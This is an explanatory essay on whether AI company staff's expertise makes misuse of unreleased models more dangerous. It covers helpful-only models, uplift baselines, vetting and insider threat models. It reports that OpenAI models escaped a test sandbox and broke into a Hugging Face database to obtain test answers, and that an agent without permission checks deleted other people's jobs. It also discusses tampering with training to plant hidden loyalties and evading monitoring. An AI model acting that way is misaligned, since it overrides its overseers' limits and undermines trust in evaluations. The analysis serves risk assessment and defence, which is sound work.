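# Whether insider expertise makes misuse of unreleased AI models more dangerous

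## Unreleased models, the people who use them and what "uplift" means

AI companies usually use a new model internally before they offer it to anyone else. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. An unreleased model is one that its developer has but the public cannot use. For weeks or months, only the developer's staff, its contractors and a few outside testers can use the model, and some of them may have versions that do not refuse any requests.

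An employee who wanted to cause serious harm, for example by helping to make a biological weapon or attacking computer networks, might therefore have a better tool than any outsider. People who study the risk disagree about how the employee's expertise affects it. Some treat internal use as low risk because the users are expert, vetted staff. Others reply that experts can get more out of such a model and are better able to act on its output.

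### Internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) excludes models still being built and counts deployment as starting when the system performs tasks for the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader term, "internal use", which also covers a publicly released model if staff run it with greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters than customers get. Under that definition, an employee's advantage can continue after release.

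Writers on the subject most readily cite GPT-4 as an example. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In the *GPT-4 System Card*, which covers the model's risks and the tests for them, the company wrote that it had spent "six months on safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before the launch. Stix and colleagues and Delaney and colleagues both count this as about six months of internal use. That reading is reasonable but goes slightly beyond the source, because OpenAI describes testing and improvement and doesn't say how many employees used GPT-4 in their daily work.

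The dates are more certain for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to the company's *System Card* (2026), early signs during training pointed to unusually strong abilities, and for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour review before opening an early version to widespread internal use. The review was meant to provide assurance that the model itself would not damage internal systems, a separate concern from employee misuse. Staff got access on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not put it on general sale, mainly because of its skill at hacking. In testing, it had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. Anthropic instead gave access to a small number of partners that maintain important software, for defensive work only. Employees therefore had some version of the model for six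 weeks before Anthropic announced that it was withholding it from ordinary customers, mainly because of its offensive abilities.

Evidence on how long other models stayed internal is patchier. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and released it in early 2024. They also cite an Anthropic employee who told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT appeared. Delaney and colleagues think the internal period has since grown shorter and give GPT-5 as an example, with three weeks of outside testing before release. They acknowledge in a note that this covers only the time that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access; OpenAI's staff may have had the model for longer. The trend could also reverse. Once a model speeds up AI research itself, its developer has a reason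 to keep it from competitors, and both groups think companies may never release some models.

### How staff access differs from customer access

The most obvious difference is capability, because during the internal period staff use a stronger model than any the company sells. The gap is as large as the latest advance, which was large for Mythos Preview. Anthropic called the model's gain in hacking ability over its predecessors "a striking leap".

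Staff may also have versions with fewer safeguards. Before release, a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests and usually adds filters that block dangerous answers. A helpful-only model is a version trained to comply with every request, including harmful ones. Developers keep such versions because they learn little about what a model can do if it refuses to try, and because, as Kwon and Casper note, unrestricted models are worth more in research and development. Delaney and colleagues point out that Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial of help with virology protocols. Anthropic was still running a helpful-only version in September 2026, when it tested how well its newer Mythos 5.1 could conduct influence campaigns. A customer who wants forbidden help from a public model must first get around the refusals, which is called jailbreaking, and may fail,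 whereas an employee with a helpful-only model can ask directly.

The last difference is in permissions. Customers use a model through an interface that the company meters and logs, while some employees can change the model's configuration or the model itself. One way is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before anything a user types. Stix and colleagues give the example of an employee who sets it so that the model always acts in that employee's interest. They also mention a loosely related incident at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Press reports in 2025, which an xAI engineer seems to have confirmed, described a system prompt telling the Grok 3 model to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Another way is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. Business customers can often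 write a system prompt and sometimes fine-tune too, but on the company's terms and with its safeguards in place. Stix and colleagues relay an account that some companies may let staff fine-tune base models, the raw versions that exist before a developer shapes them into assistants, and that the resulting variants are hard to track. The deepest access is to the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model outside the company's monitoring.

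These differences do not always occur together, and some customers now have access more like that of staff than the public's. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners who are not employees, has some of those safeguards lifted. An employee with no special role may have early access to the strongest model but no access to its helpful-only version or its weights.

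Outsiders know very little about who can use which unreleased models. Stix and colleagues can only describe possible arrangements. A company might open a new model to everyone who works there, perhaps including contractors, or to selected teams, or to a handful of leaders. The first arrangement would give access to people with very different kinds of training. Kwon and Casper explain why outsiders still know so little. They can learn about a public product from user complaints, press coverage and independent research, but they learn about internal use only if the company chooses to describe it. Delaney and colleagues want developers to count the employees and contractors at each level of access, with separate figures for those who can use models with reduced safety filters, fine-tune a model or reach the weights, including the weights of retired but still capable models. They want regulators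 to receive those figures in confidence, since a published account of the controls would help a malicious employee get past them. The public would therefore probably not see the numbers even if companies adopted the proposal in full.

### Insiders, misuse and degrees of expertise

Security specialists use "insider" in a narrow and a wide sense. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a commentary from the British defence and security institute RUSI, defines an insider narrowly, as a person who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, or who intends to. That definition covers only people who already misuse their access or plan to, so a company deciding who can use a model needs the wider sense. The wider sense covers anyone with legitimate access who could abuse it, such as an employee or contractor, though most never will.

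Delaney and colleagues distinguish an insider's misuse of a model from theft of its weights and from malicious changes to it, such as slipping poisoned data into the training of its successor. Misuse means using the model's abilities to do harm, such as developing a weapon or mounting a large cyberattack. Expertise can matter to all three, but the relevant kind differs. Corrupting a training run takes knowledge of how the company builds its models, while making a pathogen takes laboratory skill, which an excellent programmer may lack entirely.

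A person is an expert only in relation to a task. An expert has advanced training or long practice in the field of the task, whether or not that field is AI, and a novice has little or none. Several grades lie between them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) distinguishes complete novices from people with basic university training in biology, and experts in neighbouring fields from experts in the exact field. Researchers who run trials set their own cut-offs, so a "novice" in one trial can know much more than a "novice" in another.

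### Uplift and its baselines

Uplift is how much better a person does a task with a model than with the other resources available to them. The baseline is that person's chance of success without the model. Because a person can attempt a task for the first time only once, researchers usually estimate uplift by giving the model to one group, withholding it from a similar group, and comparing the results.

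Chan and colleagues define uplift differently, as the ability of AI systems to do complex research tasks faster and "with less need for human expertise". This wording implies that a model substitutes for expertise, in which case uplift would go mostly to novices. A definition that compares the same kind of person with and without the model leaves open whether novices or experts gain more.

A comparison needs a second term, and the choice of that term can change the answer completely. Take some invented numbers. Suppose that a person has a 10 per cent chance of carrying out a certain cyberattack with textbooks and a search engine, 25 per cent with the best public model and 30 per cent with an unreleased one. The unreleased model gives an uplift of 20 percentage points over the search engine and 5 over the public model. Now suppose that the public model refuses to help with the attack and the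 person cannot get round the refusal. The public model is then worth nothing for this purpose, the baseline drops back to 10 per cent, and an insider with a helpful-only version of the unreleased model gains the full 20 points. (Whether to express a gain as a difference or as a ratio is a further choice, and it matters a great deal when an expert and a novice start from different baselines.)

Trials use both kinds of baseline. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation of 100 participants that tested GPT-4 against internet access, which shows whether a new public product adds anything to what people can already find. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic's virology trial compared people using the helpful-only Mythos Preview with people who had no model and with people who had Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. The comparison with the earlier model comes closer to an insider's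 situation because it isolates what the newest model adds.

Delaney and colleagues make this second kind of comparison their standard for internal use. They argue that a developer need only show that an internal model adds no meaningful risk beyond publicly available AI systems and other tools, not that it carries no risk. The standard is sensible for deciding what a particular internal deployment contributes, but its baseline changes as public models improve. If a rival releases an equally strong public model next month, the person in the invented example can reach 30 per cent without inside access. The uplift from the internal model then falls to zero, while the chance of a successful attack stays the same. An insider with low uplift over public models therefore has little advantage over everyone else, but may still be dangerous.

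A high test score is not the same as uplift either. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting that Chan and colleagues discuss, the best model outscored virologists answering questions in their own specialities. The test did not measure how the virologists would have done with the model's help, or how anyone would have done at a laboratory bench. The people in a trial matter as much as the model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks, including one with 30 experts and another with 153 novices. An uplift figure describes a particular kind of person doing a particular task, compared with a particular alternative to using the model, so applying it to an AI company's staff requires justification.

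Delaney and colleagues divide the danger from insiders into means, motive and opportunity. Vetting mainly affects motive, while access controls and monitoring affect opportunity. Expertise belongs mainly to means, which in their account combine the insider's own skills and resources with the uplift from the internal model. Means also include the ability to act without being noticed. Isolating the effect of expertise requires holding motive fixed. Suppose an insider already wants to do harm and has access to an unreleased model. The question is whether, and by how much, expertise increases the harm this person can do with the model beyond what the same person could have done with public tools.

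## Expert staff as a safeguard and as a hazard

The trusted-insider argument is that internal use can be treated as low risk because of who the users are. No AI developer seems to have stated the whole argument in public, so any complete version has to be pieced together from how companies work and how they describe their safeguards.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's February assessment of how its models might contribute to a catastrophe, lists "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among the protections against chemical and biological weapons. Classifier guards are filters that block dangerous exchanges, and Anthropic lets some users work without them after checking who they are. Those users may be customers, but the same reasoning would cover employees. The report also lists "informal monitoring in the course of ordinary internal usage" as a safeguard,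 which suggests that Anthropic relies partly on staff noticing when a model behaves badly. Outside the companies, Stix and colleagues also treat a small, screened group as safer, and recommend tiers of internal access based on need and possibly on security clearance.

In November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. One option under debate, a bolder version of the idea, was to stop releasing new frontier models and keep them for internal use, offering the public only products built on them. That would reduce danger only if use by staff is safer than use by the public.

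Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Mills's sources mostly feared that people would lose control of the models, and the spokesperson did not mention employees' expertise. Anthropic was therefore rejecting the general idea that a model is safe because it stays inside the company, which is broader than the trusted-insider argument. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic already had an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and did not intend to release it.

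The trusted-insider argument has four premises. The staff are few and known to the company. The company has selected and vetted them. They understand the model's faults, so they make fewer mistakes with it and misread its outputs less often. They can also recognise dangerous outputs and report them.

### Few, known and vetted

A small group probably contains fewer people who want to cause a catastrophe than the general public does. If the company knows who is in the group and records what they do, it can trace misuse to a person, who could then lose their career and perhaps their freedom. Background checks, references and years of working alongside colleagues should also remove some people with bad intentions, though nobody outside the companies can say how many.

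An episode at Anthropic shows how these conditions can fail without the company noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what the company disclosed in its second risk report, in August 2026. Anthropic pays contractors to converse with its models and rate the answers, and uses the results in training. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters against biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have brought suspicious exchanges to a reviewer. About 50,000 people had access without these filters.

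Outside vendors had vetted these people. Anthropic wrote that many of the vendors lacked screening "capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", its label for people with limited resources who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. The company thought such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. Anthropic also admitted that its February report, published while the gap was open, had not counted the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

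The contractors are not the expert researchers described in the trusted-insider argument, and many of their exchanges may have been with models already on sale. But some contractors reached a model the public could not use. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few of them had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software call a model directly. They used it for work outside their assignments. Mythos Preview was available through this route for roughly two weeks, without the filters that block biological content.

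The episode also offers some evidence for trusting people with access. Anthropic had one of its models search every message people had sent during the eleven months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Staff read 62 of these that came from neither the company's own teams nor deliberate attempts to find weaknesses, plus a random sample of 30 from those attempts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might serve good or bad ends. If 50,000 weakly screened people produced no evident attempt to make a weapon, attempts are probably rare. But contractors who did not know the filters were off had little reason to try, which weakens this evidence. Anthropic concluded that other undiscovered gaps of the same kind were more likely than it had thought.

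### Expertise and accidents

Expertise is most plausibly a safeguard against accidents. A researcher who has watched a model fail many times knows which results to check, and a biologist can spot an error in a protocol that a beginner would follow. Delaney and colleagues' account of internal risk covers only intentional or goal-directed harm. They describe accidental failures, such as a model writing incorrect code because the task is beyond it, as important but outside their scope.

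Expert staff can catch a model's errors only in the work they review. In its February report, Anthropic assessed how its models might damage the company's own work, whether through bad goals or innocent mistakes. It would consider serious damage very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing what they did, but highly plausible if models routinely ran large technical projects with very little oversight, as a senior employee might. Actual practice was somewhere between the two. Staff used Claude Opus 4.6 in research, training and security, sometimes with a human operator and sometimes without. By June, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* notes, Claude was writing over 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code.

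At least one serious accident at Anthropic began with an employee's own instructions, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the August report. The employee gave an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, an open-ended task that involved starting more agents on a group of computers with access to very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the new agents to run without the usual permission checks, and nobody was monitoring them. An agent then deleted a number of other people's jobs, apparently by mistake, and staff noticed and shut it down. The employee presumably knew a great deal about AI, but the accident came from a leftover setting, which expertise does little to reveal if nobody thinks to check it.

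OpenAI's accidents were different because the models did things nobody had asked for. In July 2026, Transformer reports, the company disclosed that versions of its models without guardrails had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, to get the answers to a test of hacking ability. A day earlier, it had disclosed that another unreleased model had publicly posted results it had been told to keep private. The expertise of the specialists running these models did not prevent either incident.

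Transformer describes a hypothetical in which General Motors lets its employees race over-powered trucks inside a closed arena, where they might hurt themselves but nobody outside. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told the publication that internal AI use is more like a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not on board. His comparison fits the Hugging Face case better.

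Beginners would presumably do worse with the same agents and computers, but companies don't give them that access. Staff work with stronger models, fewer safeguards and wider permissions, so they could make fewer mistakes per task than the public and still cause more damage with each one. Anthropic evidently does not regard skill as enough of a safeguard. In its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It also asked every outside organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of safety practices, and those testers are specialists too.

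### Expertise as a means of harm

The argument that expert staff are a hazard concerns insiders who intend harm. In Delaney and colleagues' terms, serious harm requires an insider with means, motive and opportunity, meaning someone who is able and inclined to cause it and could do so undetected. A developer can therefore argue that internal use is safe by showing that any one of the three is missing, though Delaney and colleagues advise presenting evidence on all three in case one argument fails.

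The trusted-insider argument is mostly about motive and opportunity. It gives no reason to think that staff lack the means to misuse a model, and the expertise it relies on implies that they have greater means than most people.

An employee with long practice in the relevant field already knows many of the steps, can ask precise questions, and can often tell a sound answer from a plausible wrong one. The model then helps with the rest. Delaney and colleagues count the insider's skills and the model's uplift together as means, but they do not claim that skilled people gain more from a model than unskilled people do. Their account allows for either a large or a very small gain for experts, and only measurement can show which is right. They ask developers to run controlled experiments on whether an internal model gives "expert-level uplift" in weapons development compared with public models.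 Experiments that tested only beginners would not show how much the model helps a skilled insider, which is the case that worries them.

Refusals are one of the few things that limit what a skilled insider can do with a model, so Delaney and colleagues also want developers to report whether models refuse clearly harmful instructions from authorised internal users. A helpful-only model removes that limit. According to Transformer, one of the biggest worries about internal deployment is that someone with privileged access could strip out a model's safety filters and use it to run a massive cyberattack, or get the model to hand its own weights to a foreign government.

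Expertise also helps a person hide misuse. An engineer who has worked on a company's monitoring knows what it records and what it ignores, while an outsider would have to discover this by trial and error. Such details can matter a lot. In the contractor episode, a single flag determined whether Anthropic kept a record that reviewers would see.

An insider may also have outside help. Delaney and colleagues consider employees who work with foreign governments or criminal organisations. Such a partner could supply a laboratory, money or people with other training, which an AI company's employee usually lacks. Acharya and Delaney argue in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that internal models are a prime target for theft, misuse and sabotage because they may be well ahead of public ones in fields such as biotechnology and cybersecurity. They think the industry's current security is probably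 insufficient against states, and that the industry should learn from nuclear and biological research. A state that wanted such a model would have good reason to approach the people who can already use it.

The other half of the argument is that an employer cannot infer intent from skill. A company that hires the best programmers it can find selects people for skills they could misuse, without learning whether they are honest or how they will feel about the company in five years. Delaney and colleagues list personal grievances, misguided ideology and work for foreign adversaries among the reasons an insider might turn, any of which could affect a gifted employee. They accept thorough vetting, few flagged individuals and strong deterrents as evidence of safety. But they hold that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, because foreign agents in particular are hard to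 catch, and leading developers admit that their security does not yet stop the most sophisticated insiders.

Vetting staff for bad motives also misses some risks, because an attacker can use a false message or a threat to exploit an honest employee's access and skill. Delaney and colleagues therefore ask whether companies train staff to recognise manipulation and provide a confidential way to report it.

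### Attempts, successes and who would notice

The two arguments are mostly about different quantities. For deliberate misuse, a rough sum separates them:

expected successes per year = people with access × share who try × chance that a try succeeds

The trusted-insider argument is mainly about how many people have access and what share of them attempt misuse. It also covers accidents, which need to be counted separately. The opposing argument is about how likely an attempt is to succeed. Someone can consistently believe that AI company staff hardly ever attempt serious harm and that an attempt by one of them would be unusually likely to work.

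Vetted expert staff pose less overall risk than an unscreened group only if vetting reduces misuse attempts by a larger factor than the staff's skill and access raise each attempt's chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that vetted staff make a tenth as many attempts as an unscreened group of the same size. If their skill and access make each attempt five times as likely to succeed, the expected number of successes halves. If they make it twenty times as likely, the number doubles. Admitting more people or screening them less carefully also offsets the benefit of vetting, and Anthropic did both when it gave 50,000 contractors access.

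The two sides really conflict over whether staff would recognise a dangerous output and report it. Only on this point does the trusted-insider argument also include a claim about the chance of success, which skilled colleagues are supposed to lower by noticing what a wrongdoer is doing. On the opposite view, skill raises the chance, because the wrongdoer can also recognise a useful output and knows how to avoid attention. Both sides agree that experts can tell when an answer is dangerous, but they disagree about whether the first expert to see it will want to stop the harm.

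The case for trusting expert staff has some support when the model itself misbehaves, because the staff who see the problem usually have no reason to hide it. OpenAI logged the misbehaviour of the model that had published its results, withdrew it from internal use, and brought it back after improving its safeguards. According to Transformer, no law obliged the company to do so.

A human wrongdoer is harder to notice. If an employee privately asks a helpful-only model how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the only expert who sees the answer may be the person who wanted it. Colleagues would have to find out from logs, which may not show whether a request was misuse, because some staff ask for dangerous material as part of their jobs. Red-teaming, which means trying to make a model produce harmful output so that its developer can fix the weakness, leaves much the same record as misuse. Of the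 1,197 transcripts that Anthropic's search flagged, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from red-teaming exercises. The Next Web reports that staff read the 62 and a sample of the red-teaming transcripts, but does not mention anyone reading the 757. If nobody did, the review assumed that Anthropic's own employees were trustworthy, which is one of the things a search for insider misuse would need to test. Anthropic had also identified a red-teaming job at a vendor as a probable way for a malicious person to gain access.

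According to thezvi, Anthropic doesn't plan to rely only on alert colleagues and intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for problems, including "concerning behavior by insiders", meaning both people and models. It also recommends an industry-wide standard that theft or misuse should not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access. In August 2026, the company acknowledged that its monitoring did not yet cover every employee or all use of the computers that hold its most sensitive resources.

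## The kinds of expertise an insider can bring

At least four kinds of expertise matter to an insider who wants to misuse a model, and someone can have any one of them without the others. For example, a person who can grow a virus could do quite different kinds of harm from a person who knows how a company monitors its computers.

Elicitation skill is the ability to get a model to perform as well as it can. It ranges from wording a request well and noticing when the model has gone off track to connecting the model to other software or training it further. Staff at an AI developer practise this every day, and hardly anyone else has had time to learn how an unreleased model behaves.

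Field knowledge is knowledge of the subject relevant to the harm, such as virology or network security. It helps a person ask a model the right questions and judge its answers. Chan and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete novices.

Practical skill is the ability to carry out a plan. In a laboratory, much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and written instructions convey badly, such as how to handle cells without contaminating them. Hacking also takes practice, but a model can do much of it unaided because it consists of typing commands and reading the results, whereas laboratory work needs a person or a robot to handle the materials.

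Organisational knowledge covers how a particular company works, including who approves what, where it keeps its most valuable systems and, in broad terms, what it monitors. It is the only one of the four kinds of expertise that a person gets mainly by working there. Outsiders can have the other three, and employees who leave keep them, but their knowledge of the company goes out of date.

Two experiments with novices show that a person can have one of these kinds of expertise without another. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices used several leading models to work on computer-based biology problems. They outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert results, so the models evidently supplied much of the field knowledge the novices lacked. But the novices often did worse than the models working alone, which suggests that they lacked elicitation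 skill or overruled the models' correct answers.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory study in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with access to models, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models gave usable instructions for routine procedures, but on a harder task they often recommended the wrong materials. Models have improved since mid-2025, so these results may understate what novices could do now.

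### Access, authority and knowledge

In nuclear security, the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) lists three attributes that give insiders an advantage over outsiders. Access covers the places, equipment, computer systems and information that insiders are authorised to reach for their jobs. Authority is permission to carry out operations and sometimes to direct other employees. Knowledge is familiarity with the facility and its systems, which can range from limited to expert and may help a person get past the protections.

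An insider has at least one of these attributes but may not need all three. The IAEA gives the example of a manager at headquarters who can rarely enter a nuclear site but could issue a counterfeit order to send material somewhere else.

Of the attributes the IAEA lists (access, authority and knowledge), only knowledge is a kind of expertise. As the IAEA defines it, it corresponds to organisational knowledge. Access and authority come with a position, regardless of the holder's abilities. The list leaves out nuclear physics and skill in building a weapon, probably because the guide is about theft and sabotage at nuclear facilities. It is meant to prevent the theft of nuclear material even by someone who has no idea how to use it.

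Stealing a model's weights is similar. Misusing a model for biological harm is different, because an employee who asks it about pathogens doesn't remove or damage anything. Any harm depends on what the employee, or someone helping them, can do elsewhere. An AI company therefore needs to consider elicitation skill, field knowledge and practical skill as well as the IAEA's three attributes.

The IAEA also recommends limiting what insiders know, along with their access and authority, whereas in the trusted-insider argument staff knowledge is a protection. The two positions are compatible if they refer to different kinds of knowledge. Staff can avoid accidents more easily if they know a model's faults, but knowledge of the company's defences helps a wrongdoer. A company can therefore teach all staff how its models fail while limiting who knows how it looks for misuse.

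According to the IAEA, an insider can hold any position, senior or junior, and vendors and visiting inspectors with authorised access also count.

### Four hard cases

Job titles are a poor guide to which kinds of expertise someone has, so the table gives only rough judgements about a typical person in each of four jobs.

| Insider | Elicitation skill | Field knowledge | Practical skill | Organisational knowledge |
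|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineer with no biology | High | High in AI, some in computer security, none in biology | High in software, none in a laboratory | High |
| Biologist who tests a model for weapons knowledge | Moderate | High in biology | Often high in a laboratory | Low |
| Security engineer | Moderate | High in computer security | High in defending and attacking networks | High |
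| Executive with little technical skill | Low | Low | Low | Broad but short on detail |

A model could supply much of the biology that the machine-learning engineer lacks, at least in theory. The engineer would probably get more from it than Hong and colleagues' participants did, since they were mostly undergraduates and had only four hours of training in using the models. But the engineer could still believe a plausible but wrong answer, and a model can coach someone through laboratory work but can't do it for them.

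Automation may change this in time. Chan and colleagues describe a robotic system, directed by AI models, that grew and maintained cells about as well as people do by hand. An engineer would need this equipment as well as the model, and few software engineers have it.

The biologist has the field knowledge and laboratory skill the engineer lacks, and may use a helpful-only model as part of the job, as some participants in Anthropic's virology trial did. Chan and colleagues expect experts in the exact field to gain mostly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, because they already have basic competence. The biologist probably knows little about the company but, like a red-teamer, has less need to hide. If a developer could screen only a few people very thoroughly, the obvious choice would be those with both laboratory skill and access to helpful-only models.

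The security engineer needs little of what a model could teach about hacking, but the model can search more software for weaknesses, and for longer, than one person could. The IAEA's method is also hard to apply to this engineer, because a company can't withhold knowledge of its defences from the people who build them. But the security engineer is no better prepared to carry out a biological attack than the machine-learning engineer.

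The executive is the closest match to the IAEA's headquarters manager. In *AI Integrity*, a report on secret changes to AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) observe that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Until now, an executive without technical skill has needed other people to do the technical work, and any of them might refuse or report it. A sufficiently capable model could do that work instead, so the main gain for this insider may be that fewer people have to know about it. Stix and colleagues also warn that if a company restricts a model to its leaders, there may be little or no meaningful oversight of how they use it.

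Junior insiders can also pose a risk. Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior researchers and engineers work directly with training systems, data and weights, and attract less attention than executives do. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models, cites an incident at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, as a sign that even junior insiders could seriously threaten models.

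An unreleased model may be able to supply organisational knowledge, the one kind of expertise that other models seem unable to provide because companies don't publish their internal workings. Stix and colleagues think a company could give an internal model access to its code, including the code for its safety, security and oversight systems, for instance to review changes. If the model answered questions about everything it could read, an employee could learn about parts of the company well outside their own job. Developers can prevent this by limiting what the model can read or who can get that information from it, but they have to recognise that the risk comes from staff as well as from the model.

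### Which harms fit the staff

AI companies mainly build and run models and the software around them, so most of their technical staff probably have skills closer to those of a machine-learning or security engineer than a biologist. This is an inference from the companies' work, not a count of their employees. If it is right, staff expertise is much more useful for cyberattacks, theft of weights and covert changes to models than for biological weapons.

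Stix and colleagues write that a rogue employee could, for example, misuse an internal model directly, exploit the next generation of models for personal ends, or tamper with the training of later models. An employee who tampered with training could subtly alter the training data or the measures the company uses to evaluate a model, and the hidden behaviour would carry over into its successors. This would produce a line of models loyal to that employee. They raise these possibilities in a note, as outside the scope of their report, and don't estimate how likely any of them is.

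The harm from tampering happens within AI itself, so a researcher who trains models already has the field knowledge, practical skill and organisational knowledge, and needs no laboratory or unusual materials. Delaney and colleagues warn that sabotage of AI research could compound over time and be hard to detect. Banerjee and Aarne consider insiders moderately likely to attempt such attacks and rank states as the most likely attackers. They think the threat of prosecution deters insiders somewhat, but that legitimate access and detailed knowledge of the systems make success more feasible for those who do try.

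Staff skills are well suited to tampering, so some employees could do great damage, but this is weaker evidence that an unreleased model makes them more dangerous. A skilled insider could try to steal or tamper with a model without much help from it. Misuse involves using the model as a tool, and the misuse that best fits the skills of technical staff is a cyberattack. The employee may already have most of the necessary skills, and a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview can carry out many of the steps itself, so one person at a computer might have nearly everything the attack requires.

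Most of these staff have less useful expertise for biological weapons, because they lack both knowledge of the field and laboratory skill. A lone engineer would face the practical barriers that stopped most of Hong and colleagues' participants, and perhaps worse ones, since half of those participants were studying biological subjects. Chan and colleagues also expect limited expertise and the physical work to keep constraining lone actors.

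Groups face fewer limits because, as Chan and colleagues note, they can pool skills and equipment. A machine-learning engineer and a laboratory biologist could together have all four kinds of expertise, and only one would need to work for the AI company.

A developer that relied on this mismatch would be arguing that its staff lack the means to cause biological harm. Delaney and colleagues think this kind of argument is the most likely to weaken as models improve. Of those means, models already supply field knowledge best, so the argument that an engineer could not make a biological weapon now depends mainly on the engineer lacking laboratory skill and materials, and on the difficulty of finding a partner who has them.

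## How to compare an expert's gain with a novice's

Even if researchers knew exactly how much an unreleased model would help a laboratory biologist, a software engineer and someone with no training, they could still disagree about who gains most. One might compare ratios and another differences, which often rank people in opposite orders. Researchers would also have to decide how to weigh a small gain for millions of people against a large gain for a few thousand.

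### Ratios and differences

Relative gain is a person's chance of success with the model divided by their chance without it, which is the baseline. Absolute gain is their chance with the model minus the baseline. The table shows both for one attack, using invented numbers.

| Person | Without the model | With the model | Relative gain | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1% | 0.4% | 4 times | 0.3 percentage points |
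| Expert | 20% | 30% | 1.5 times | 10 percentage points |

The novice gains far more by ratio. But if 1,000 novices and 1,000 experts attempted the attack, the model would add three successes among the novices and 100 among the experts. Estimating how many more attacks will succeed requires the absolute gain.

In their September 2026 review, Chan and colleagues suggest that states and groups with similar resources may get less relative uplift because they can already do so much, but that even modest improvements could matter more in absolute terms when such a group also has specialists, private data and advanced laboratories. The review gives no measurements of this. It also concerns organisations, and a lone employee of an AI company would have few of those resources outside AI itself. Chan and colleagues want evaluators to report uplift separately for each level of expertise.

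The ratio is still useful as an early warning. If the next model quadrupled the novice's chance again, it would reach 1.6 per cent, and two more quadruplings would take it to almost 26 per cent, close to the expert's. An evaluator who looked only at the first gain of 0.3 points might not anticipate that rise.

Ratios are hard to estimate when the baseline is tiny. In a control group of 75 novices, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success, probably nobody would succeed, and the researchers could not calculate a ratio. By the usual rule for sample sizes, a trial would need about 4,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent among novices, but only about 290 to detect a rise from 20 to 30 per cent among experts. A trial of ordinary size that finds no significant gain for novices therefore can't rule out a quadrupling of their success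 rate.

Researchers often avoid this problem by marking partial work, such as a written plan, instead of counting successes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's trials with experts, participants' raw scores for laboratory protocols were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just under the company's preset threshold of 2. However, a protocol with twice the marks may be much more or much less than twice as likely to work. A threshold of 2 is also harder for any model to reach when the participants are more skilled, because someone who already earns more than half the available marks cannot double their score.

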